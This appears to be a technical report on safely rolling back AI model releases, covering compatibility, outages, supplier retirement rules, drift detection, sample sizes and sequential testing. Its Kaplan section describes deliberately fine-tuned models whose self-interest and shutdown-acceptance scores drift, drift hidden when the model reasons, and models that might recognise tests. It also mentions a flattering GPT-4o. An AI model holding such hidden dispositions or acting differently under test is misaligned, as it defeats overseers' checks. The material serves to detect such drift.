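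Customers who ran the agent on Google's machines and read only its answers had to change only the version name. Those who ran the tools on their own computers had to rewrite part of their software, and the old agent was due to shut down 18 days later. The safe way to switch is to make the software accept both agents' calls while the old agent is still in service, and then activate the new one. If the new agent proves worse, the customer can return to the old one without changing the software, as long as Google still serves it. A customer who replaced the software and the agent together would have to reverse both.

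Rollback is harder when agent sessions are in progress. A model reads its session history with each request, so after a rollback the old version will find tool calls in a format it may never have seen, and it may imitate them or mix the two formats. The operator can translate the history into the old format or let each session finish on the version that began it. Letting sessions finish is reasonable if the new version is only somewhat less capable. If the new version is leaking data or taking harmful actions, the operator should stop its sessions and restart them on the old version, with a log of what the agent has already done so that it doesn't repeat an email or payment.

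User memory can carry a fault back into the old version. If a flattering model has saved a note that someone's business plan is brilliant, the model that replaces it will read the same note. Amazon labels stored data with the version of the format that wrote it. If each memory were similarly labeled with the model version that wrote it, an operator could find and remove the suspect entries. Caches are simpler because stored intermediate calculations work only with the weights that produced them, so each version needs its own cache. But the old version may start with an empty cache after a rollback, so it will need extra capacity for the first requests.

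### When going back makes things worse

On 1 August 2012, a faulty release cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million, and an attempt to undo the release made the fault worse. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight had written new code for a type of retail order and installed it in stages on the servers that sent orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code ran whenever an order carried a certain flag, a yes-or-no marker that Knight had previously used to switch on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and nobody had tested the function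 since. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent orders to the market without stopping.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders kept arriving and now triggered Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this worsened the problem but did not estimate how much of the loss it caused. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

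The old code was safe only if it received no flagged orders. Under Amazon's ordering rule, Knight should have stopped the systems sending flagged orders (the writers) before restoring the old code on the servers (the readers). Disconnecting the order router would have been even safer, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do that. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails containing "Power Peg disabled" had given staff a clue to the cause, but Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

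The SEC's order lists the rules Knight broke, but Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* points out that this doesn't explain why the engineers' actions made sense to them at the time. Removing the newest code is usually a sensible response to an unexplained fault, and Hilton recommends it. It failed here because Knight had given an old flag a new meaning.

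A rollback can also bring back a security or safety flaw that a later version fixed. If Cloudflare had returned its GLM-5.3 service to an earlier configuration a week after the September 2026 repair, the service would have started leaking customers' text again. Users may also find it easier to get dangerous help from an old version of a model. Operators should mark each stored version as fit or unfit for return, and update the marks whenever they repair a serious fault. An engineer may remember why the last release was urgent, but a fixed rule can use that reason only if someone has recorded it in a form the rule can check. If no stored version is fit, operators can either release a new version that fixes the problem or shut the service down.

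Returning safely to an earlier version is harder when a release bundles several changes. If one release contains both a security repair and a prompt that lowers quality, a full rollback removes both. The operator can avoid this by releasing them separately or giving each its own switch. Training changes are much harder to separate once they are in the same weights. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several such changes, and the company would probably have had to retrain the model to remove only the harmful ones. An operator can sometimes keep a repaired filter while returning to old weights, but the combination needs its own tests.

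### Rehearsing the rollback and keeping access to it

Amazon tests rollbacks because code reviewers can easily miss problems like the longer interval between signals. In a copy of the live service with simulated traffic, a team installs the new version on about half of the servers, then on the rest, and then rolls it back in the same steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every interface and background job to run at least once. Pokkunuri describes two test environments where faults went unnoticed because the old and new versions never ran together, as they would in real use. One had a single server for each service, and in the other the team updated all the servers at once to save time. For an AI model, the test should also include half-finished agent sessions and memories written by the new version.

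Even a well-tested rollback fails if engineers can't give the command. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services went down or became badly unreliable. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that staff found the cause within minutes but took hours to reverse it. The company runs its models on hundreds of clusters, or groups of servers, managed by a program called Kubernetes. A new monitoring service made every server send demanding requests to the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that administers a cluster. These requests overwhelmed the control plane in most of the large clusters, and programs could no longer look up one another's addresses.

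Alarms went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to have trouble. They needed to remove the monitoring service, but the command had to go through the overloaded control plane. They tried to reduce the load by shrinking clusters and blocking some requests, and they added control-plane servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Some clusters took longer because many services were simultaneously downloading what they needed to restart.

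Nearly all of the delay was execution lag. The rollout kept reaching clusters until 3:20, so an automatic trigger might have stopped it a few minutes early, but a rollback command sent through the same control plane would have got stuck too. Testing had not revealed the fault because it appeared only in clusters above a certain size. Stored copies of the addresses then kept services working for a while, which hid the damage as the rollout spread.

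OpenAI promised to build emergency access to the control plane that works in any circumstances, and to deliberately release bad changes to test whether its systems detect and reverse them. Other operators should check whether a bad release could disable anything their rollback depends on, such as the staff login system or the storage for old weights.

### What suppliers promise their customers

A company that rents a model can return to an earlier version only while the supplier still serves it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish rules on model availability. Google has one set for the Gemini API, its direct service for developers, and another for its cloud platform, which offers both fixed model names and aliases that always point to the latest stable model.

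| Supplier | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement | Automatic upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Fail | None at retirement |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail | None at retirement |
| Google, Gemini API | Varies by model | Fail, or go to a newer model | Yes, for some models |
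| Google, cloud platform | Date announced after the next stable version is out; new access ends a month before retirement | Usually fail | Only through aliases |
| Microsoft, Azure | Date usually set at launch, 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Fail or go to a newer model, depending on the customer's setting | Customer's choice, except that reserved capacity never upgrades automatically |

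Requesting a model by name does not guarantee that the same model will keep answering. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers who had named 3.7 in their code could no longer return to it. Rejecting their requests would have been more disruptive, but it would have made the change obvious.

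Notice periods are not fully reliable either. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice instead of the six-month minimum OpenAI states for generally available models, and it lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. One complaint in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum is that the shutdown comes "without required notice". Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, although the minimum for previews is two weeks according to a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*.

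Azure customers with standard deployments have the most control. They can have a deployment upgrade automatically when Azure adopts a new default version or when the current version retires, or they can refuse automatic upgrades and let the deployment stop working at retirement. Microsoft keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date so customers can switch back. It recommends manual upgrades for high-risk uses, upgrades at retirement for important ones, and early automatic upgrades for the rest.

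The advice to let important deployments upgrade at retirement is questionable, because this is the only kind of upgrade that a customer can't reverse, as the old version is removed when the new one arrives. Azure retired two versions of GPT-4o this way on 31 March 2026 and moved their standard deployments to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available in that type of deployment. It is safer to test the replacement early and switch manually months before the old version retires.

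After switching to a new model, a customer can roll back only until the old one retires. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. A customer who spends 50 of those 60 days testing the replacement before switching will have only 10 days to switch back. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again one day, but customers can't plan on regaining access.

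Customers should look up the model's retirement date for the service they use. Anthropic's dates do not apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude models that Google manages. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported finding no shutdown date for that model on one Google service and a date of 20 October 2026 on another. Microsoft grants no extensions, but Google postponed one image model's retirement from October 2026 to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

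### Testing an upgrade before accepting it

Chishti and colleagues propose that, before adopting a new model, customers write a "production contract" listing measurable requirements for their own application, and group their tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" then compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the upgrade for review if any group falls short. For a programming assistant, the contract might require that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, that all structured output follow the agreed format, and that security tests find no violations.

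Scoring each group of tasks separately can reveal a failure that an average would hide. Chishti and colleagues tested 25 prompts on seven Claude models and found that database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, while structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. Either change could stop a customer's software from working, even if the new model was better overall.

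The trial is too small to show how well a gate would work in practice. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and ran each prompt too few times to rule out luck. A model that fails one time in ten would pass all five of five runs 59% of the time. A customer would need about 59 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate on a task is below 5%.

A gate also works only if the customer can refuse the upgrade. When a supplier sends requests to a newer model without asking, the same tests can reveal the change but can't prevent it. The customer can still use them before a rollback to check the old model with current prompts and data.

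### GPT-4o and users who could only protest

ChatGPT consumers cannot pin a model version, and they can trigger a rollback only by protesting. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who liked the older model's tone objected strongly, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice before any later retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

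The protest worked partly because OpenAI still had GPT-4o and the capacity to run it. Restoring the popular model also brought back a known safety weakness. Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the campaign to save the model was evidence of how strongly it influenced people. But Willison notes that suddenly losing a model they rely on for advice could be painful for users. OpenAI could have avoided much of that distress by running the two models side by side for a time, with better safeguards on the old one.

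On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but many users could not have chosen it because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Subscribers complained again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal. Business customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers who pay for the API can use two date-stamped versions of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027.

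## Choosing signals that can justify a rollback

Even with a safe earlier version available, an operator needs evidence that the current one is worse before rolling back. In most of the published incidents, the metrics the operator was watching did not provide that evidence. To justify a rollback, a signal has to reflect harm to users and stand out from the ordinary randomness of a model's answers.

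### Signals ranked by how directly they show harm

The table ranks five common signals, with the most direct evidence of harm at the top.

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output or stray characters | A visible fault in a single answer | Misses bad answers that are well formed |
| Task failure rate | Work that users did not get done | Rises when users bring harder tasks |
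| Fixed test questions scored by an AI judge | Quality on a chosen set of questions | The questions or the judge may miss the fault |
| User ratings | Approval | Users may approve of flattery or of a confident mistake |
| Complaints | Dissatisfaction among people who choose to write | Publicity can increase them when the model has not changed |

Malformed output is the first signal to use because a program can check every answer for it without anyone judging quality. Examples include JSON that does not parse, a tool call with a missing field, or a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence. The check needs some context, since Thai characters are correct when the user asked for a translation. Comparing the new version's rate of flagged answers with the old version's on the same traffic avoids most of this problem.

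Operators can count task failures directly when the result is easy to check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Otherwise they need a substitute, such as how often users repeat a request or ask for a human. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) counts retries and human review among the costs of a deployed system, so a model that needs more attempts to reach the same result scores worse. It also warns that a tiny average loss of accuracy can do serious harm if it falls on rare, high-severity cases. Operators should therefore count failures separately for each level of severity, because a single unauthorised payment matters more than many clumsy sentences.

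Fixed test questions remove the effect of changing demand, since both versions answer the same ones, but a broken model may still answer them well. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and it developed new ones that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably. Other operators could check their own questions by running them on deliberately damaged copies of the service. A question that every damaged copy answers as well as the working one is little help in detecting faults.

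Ratings and complaints rank low because they record users' reactions, and the GPT-4o update showed that users can react well to a worse model. They are still worth collecting because an annoyed user may report a fault that nobody had thought to look for, which a check for one specific fault, such as stray characters, would miss.

### A changed model is not always a worse one

Several methods detect that a model has changed without measuring whether it has improved or declined. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple one, a behavioural drift statistic:

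**D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]**

Here x is a request drawn from the service's traffic, and t and t+1 are consecutive versions. The function g gives the type of outcome a version produces for the request, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome. To estimate D, the operator runs both versions on a fixed set of requests and counts the disagreements.

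D can reveal a change that doesn't show up in an overall rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, a new version refuses 30 that the old version answered and answers 30 that the old version refused. The refusal rate is unchanged, but D is 6%, and the operator has 60 requests to inspect. The new version is worse if the newly answered requests ask for help with fraud, but it may be better if they are harmless questions that the old version wrongly refused.

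As Abbas and colleagues point out, a D above zero is therefore not a failure in itself. D also cannot detect a change in an answer's content when the outcome type stays the same. If a model starts answering every tax question wrongly, D is still zero, so they recommend scoring correctness as well.

Randomness is a further problem because a model can produce different outcomes for the same request on two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which two runs of the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. A D of 6% is hard to interpret until the operator has measured D between two runs of the old version.

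Customers cannot see their supplier's releases, so they have more use for tests that detect any change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses where suppliers offer models) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one change per endpoint per year.

Each hourly request consisted of the letter "x" and asked for a single token in reply. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a probability, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20 of these. The logarithms are much more informative than the chosen token because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which shifts the probabilities slightly even for a meaningless prompt. But the logarithms also vary between identical requests, partly because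 the server processes each one alongside a different set of other users' requests, so a single odd reading does not prove that the model has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared the averages of 24 hourly readings with those of the 24 before them. They calculated each token's mean log probability in both sets, then averaged the absolute differences to get S. In the formal version of the test, the analyst shuffles the 48 readings into two random groups many times and counts how often the shuffled S is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. For the live endpoints, they reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They chose this strict rule because they had no record of true changes to check their alarms against.

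Hourly tracking of one endpoint costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for hourly tests on 100 algebra questions. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Detection takes longer than an hour, however, because the later set of readings takes a day to fill after a change.

S does not show what changed or whether users are worse off. On one endpoint the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system converts tokens into text. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius would not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37 were regressions, or even how many were real.

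In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes without using log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, return log probabilities. They instead search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. A slight change in the weights then makes the model choose the same token every time. In 23 days they found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size that some customers may have found better.

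*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 requests, converts the short answers into lists of numbers and tests whether their distribution has moved away from a baseline. In trials it detected a new model, new serving software and lower numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a small cut in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A supplier's move to other hardware after a machine failed set off one of the system's live alarms. On another supplier's endpoint, almost every check produced an alarm, so an alarm there would be useless as grounds for a rollback.

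Detectors of this kind are better for starting an investigation, and they can also help confirm that a rollback worked. An operator can store the old version's readings before a release and compare them with readings taken after the rollback. A mismatch would suggest that part of the new version, such as a line in the prompt, is still in place.

### Kaplan's calibrated test for harmful drift

A test used to justify a rollback should measure a specified kind of behaviour, and the operator should know the smallest change it can detect. Kaplan built such a test for a model's "disposition", meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. The method resembles how a laboratory checks a scale, first against itself and then against known weights.

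The test has three sets of prompts. The first has 30 questions on self-interest, which test whether the model turns down resources or access that its task does not need. The second has 30 questions on oversight, which test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A separate model wrote six versions of each of these 60 questions. The third set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. An AI classifier, Llama 3.3 70B, labels the answers, and the score is the share labeled "aligned", such as refusals of harmful requests.

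In the null test, every model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any difference in the scores is noise. Across 40 model configurations, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. Without such a test, an operator might have mistaken a 3-point drop caused by noise for a regression.

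Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones so that the amount of harmful training was known. Kaplan mainly compared the results with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning can change behaviour. For example, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice alone reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

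The test's resolution is the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its scores varied little. For Llama, and for Qwen without reasoning, it was about 6.5 to 11 points. On the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so an operator who wants to detect smaller changes should add questions before looking for a better classifier. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

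Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and this made a large difference to the results. The table shows how many percentage points its self-interest score changed compared with the model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

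Harmful training changed the model, but reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers. With reasoning on, a model trained on data in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful was indistinguishable from one trained on good advice. The same model gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off, and it gave harmful advice on 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first. Readings of the model's internal activations also changed steadily as the share of harmful training answers increased.

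At the 75% dose, a few sentences of reasoning (256 tokens) cut the drift from 21 points to 5. The model does not seem to have been concealing a harmful intention, since its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect.

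This matters for rollback because an operator can change reasoning effort in a moment, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. A company could release a model with a hidden fault in its weights that passes every test with reasoning on and behaves worse only when the company lowers the effort weeks later. The new setting would look like the cause, and restoring the old one would hide the fault again without removing it. Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models with reasoning on and off.

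A single overall score would also have missed the drift. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, training on only harmful content moved the combined score by just 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. By contrast, an operator who relied only on the internal reading for power-seeking could easily have rolled back a harmless update. Training on correct advice moved that reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, although the model's answers on self-interest were no less aligned than before.

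The judge does not have to be more capable than the model it scores. A consistent bias affects both versions alike and cancels out in the comparison, unless the judge cannot detect the fault at all. A model that recognises the test and behaves differently is a harder problem. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they look like tests, but the most test-like questions did not show more or less drift than the others.

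The evidence comes from two small models with deliberately induced drift. Kaplan did not test any supplier's real updates, and nobody yet knows whether reasoning hides drift as thoroughly in larger models. The unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest change the test could detect, so an operator comparing two versions should run both on the same servers.

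### How many answers a comparison needs

Kaplan's resolution equals 2.8 standard errors, the standard error being the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. The same figure leads to a formula for planning a comparison. If the old version succeeds at a rate of p₁ and the new one at p₂, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly:

**n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

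Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) give the general version of the formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84) squared. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in square brackets measure how much pass-or-fail results vary. Because the difference between the rates is squared, detecting a regression half as large takes about four times as many answers.

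Suppose a success rate falls from 70% to 67%. The rates in this example and the next are illustrative. The bracket is 0.431 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so the operator needs about 3,800 answers from each version. Collecting them takes 19 hours if each version produces 200 scored answers an hour. Detecting a rare fault takes a similar number of answers even when its frequency doubles. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model.

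Suppose a routing error sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, where the success rate is 50% instead of 90%. The overall rate falls by 0.32 points, from 90% to 89.68%, and by the formula the operator needs about 140,000 answers per version to detect the drop. If the operator compares the faulty server pool directly with a healthy one, the difference is 40 points and the formula gives 17 answers from each pool. About 20 is safer, because the formula is only approximate for small samples. Even if the operator waits for ordinary traffic to reach the faulty pool, 20 answers will arrive within about 2,500 requests.

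Operators should therefore record the server pool, hardware platform, model, reasoning setting and prompt version with every scored answer, and compare scores only between answers produced under the same conditions. According to Anthropic, the 2025 routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

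Splitting the data creates more comparisons, which makes false alarms more likely. Testing fifty groups at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average even if nothing were wrong. Naqvi and colleagues advise a stricter level for several comparisons. Dividing 5% by 50 gives 0.1%, which raises the requirement in the faulty-pool example from 17 answers to 36, still a tiny fraction of 140,000.

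The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to six rewordings of one question are correlated. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of answers in each cluster and ICC is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. With 20 answers per cluster and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample size almost doubles. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between rewordings increased the variance of a comparison by up to three times. Requests from one user's session are probably also correlated, especially if they all go to the same server.

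An operator usually needs fewer questions to compare two versions if both answer the same ones and their answers are compared pair by pair, because this removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. This is easy with a fixed set of questions. With live traffic, the operator can send copies of some requests to both versions and show the user only one answer.

### Checking every hour without multiplying false alarms

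The sample-size formula applies when an operator collects a fixed number of answers and tests them once, but an operator watching a dashboard may test every hour. If nothing is wrong, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing each hour's answers separately would give at least one false alarm on 71% of days, assuming the 24 tests are independent.

Repeatedly testing all the answers collected so far can still cause false alarms. Successive results resemble one another, so false alarms build up more slowly than if each check used only new answers, but every check is another chance for random variation to cross the alarm threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) warns that repeated testing in A/B tests can push false positives far above the stated rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows this effect in 1,000 simulated surveys with no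 real difference to find. Testing after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, greatly increased the false positives from ordinary p-values, while a method designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

Such methods can use e-values, which are measures of evidence that stay valid no matter when the operator stops testing. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) explains them in terms of betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new answer, at odds that are fair if the model has not changed. The e-value is the gambler's current wealth. No strategy makes money on average at fair odds, so a large e-value is evidence that the model has changed.

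Suppose the old version fails on 10% of requests, and the operator bets that the new one fails on 20%. Each failure then multiplies the score by 2 (20% divided by 10%), and each success multiplies it by 8/9 (80% divided by 90%). If the failure rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If the rate has risen to 20%, the score typically grows by about 4.5% per request and passes 100 after roughly 100 requests.

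The operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100. The rule rests on Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives in a form equivalent to this, for a model that has not changed:

**Pr(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α**

The limit holds because the game is fair. If a gambler who starts with 1 had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, stopping at that point would bring a profit on average, which fair odds rule out. Because the limit covers every moment at once, the operator can check every hour, or after every answer, without raising the risk of a false alarm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies the inequality to model monitoring and notes that the limit holds no matter when or why monitoring stops. The right α depends on how much harm an unnecessary rollback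 would do.

Richter and colleagues turned this into a test for language models. They give the same prompts to a baseline model and the current one, score each answer for a behaviour such as toxicity, and train a small neural network on the earlier scores to place the next bet. They tried the test on three models they had fine-tuned to remove their safety training. It could detect the change with hundreds of prompts, and for Llama 3 it detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

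Their test also has a tolerance setting that lets an operator ignore changes too small to matter. It reduces the winnings from every bet, so the score tends to grow only if the change exceeds a chosen size. But the test measures the size of a change and not its direction, so a model that had become much less toxic could also set off the alarm. Someone has to check which way the behaviour moved before treating an alarm as evidence of a regression. The simpler bet in the illustration avoids this problem because it pays out only on failures.

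Monitoring for months can also delay detection of a rise in failures. In the same illustration, the score typically shrinks by about 3.6% per answer while the failure rate stays at 10%, so it is almost zero after 1,000 answers. If the failure rate then doubles, the score will take about 930 more answers to reach 100, instead of about 100 answers.

A method called an e-detector solves this by starting a new bet at every observation and either adding up the winnings from all the bets or taking the largest. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, explain that the threshold of 1/α then guarantees instead that, if nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. With one observation an hour, a threshold of 100 guarantees an average of only about four days between false alarms. An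 operator who wants to average at least a year needs a threshold of about 8,760.

A bet works only if it roughly anticipates how the model will get worse, so a fixed measure can miss an unexpected fault. Zhou and colleagues therefore revise the bet as data arrives, in some versions by using a language model to generate possible explanations of what has changed. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, their method detected changes faster than fixed measures at the same rate of false alarms. It needs a sample from before the change for comparison. Thirty examples were enough in their experiments, though the mathematical guarantee holds only as the sample grows large.

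Bets that learn from the past can also adapt too slowly. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) shows that a long quiet history delays detection for one such method, because the bets stay fitted to the old pattern. The evidence of the change also weakens over time, so a monitor that adapts slowly may have less to learn from. An operator knows when releases happen, so it can reduce the problem by starting a new score at each one. It still needs a continuous monitor for changes that nobody thinks of as releases, such as the load-balancing change that worsened Claude's routing error.

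E-values limit false alarms caused by chance, but an e-value can still cross its threshold because users are asking harder questions. To get evidence against the new version specifically, the operator should compute the e-value from the difference in performance between the new and old versions on the same traffic.

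## Building an automatic trigger: methods and results from software operations

Software companies have run automatic triggers for years, and many of these also compare a new version with the old one on the same traffic. They mostly watch for crashes, errors and delays, which a program can count without judging an answer. Their results show how well automatic rollback works when the signal is easy to measure. Even then, it can be hard to tell which of many recent changes caused a fault.

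### One automatic rollback, step by step

Google's example of a release that fails 20% of requests shows the usual steps. The canary receives 5% of traffic, and the old version handles the rest and acts as the control group. Because the overall error rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise, the monitoring program counts errors separately for each version, and finds that about 20% of requests fail in the canary and very few fail in the control group. It compares the gap with a threshold that the service's owner set in advance. If the gap is too large, the system stops the rollout, notifies the owner, and either returns the canary's traffic to the old version or calls an engineer.

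The two groups have to run at the same time because before-and-after comparisons are unreliable. Google points out that moving all traffic at once from an old set of servers to a new one amounts to such a comparison. Even with a proper control group, a badly chosen measurement period can distort the results. If a canary runs for 30 minutes but the monitoring program counts errors over the past hour, errors from before the release can count against the new version.

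Meta puts every change to its production code and configuration through automatic checks. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that each check combines a measurement, such as the share of failed requests, with a threshold and a list of the rollout stages where it applies. The threshold can be fixed (processor use must stay below 90%, for example), or it can limit the difference from a control group. Meta found that comparing with a control group worked better for slow regressions and for those that depend on traffic, since daily and weekly cycles affect both groups alike. Owners can leave the smallest canaries off the list of stages, because a few chance failures there could push the measurement past the threshold. When a check fails, most of Meta's production systems restore the previous version, and some pause the rollout and call the engineer on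 duty. The owner receives the name of the failed check, the measurement and a link to charts of the rollout.

Over one year, Meta cut the false positive rate of these checks from 12.1% to 2.7%. This is probably the share of alarms that were false, because two engineers confirmed it by reviewing 500 random failed checks. If so, precision rose from about 88% to 97%. Meta judged past alarms partly by what happened next. If a team released the same change again after a rollback, for example, the alarm may well have been false. Owners could also replay a proposed check against 30 days of data to see which real incidents it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. They needed to see both, because a check too loose to ever fail raises no false alarms. Most owners never changed a new service's default checks, so improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual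 owners write better checks.

### Alarm-driven reversal at Amazon and Slack

Amazon monitors most releases with alarms instead of having someone watch them, according to *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, a 2020 article by the engineer Clare Liguori that AWS later submitted to NIST. Each service has a high-severity alarm that goes off when errors, delays or the load on its machines pass set limits. A release starts on "one box", a single machine or similarly small unit that handles at most 10% of requests in its area. A fault there may affect too few of the service's requests to set off its main alarm, so this stage has additional alarms that count only the requests the one box served.

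The release then waits at least an hour after the one-box stage, at least 12 hours after the first group of data centres, and at least two to four hours after each later group. It typically reaches all of Amazon's regions in four or five business days. A bake period can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, so that a release does not pass only because it had too little traffic to reveal a fault. Some teams install a new version on 5% of their machines at a time but restore the old one on 33% at a time, because speed matters more once they know something is wrong.

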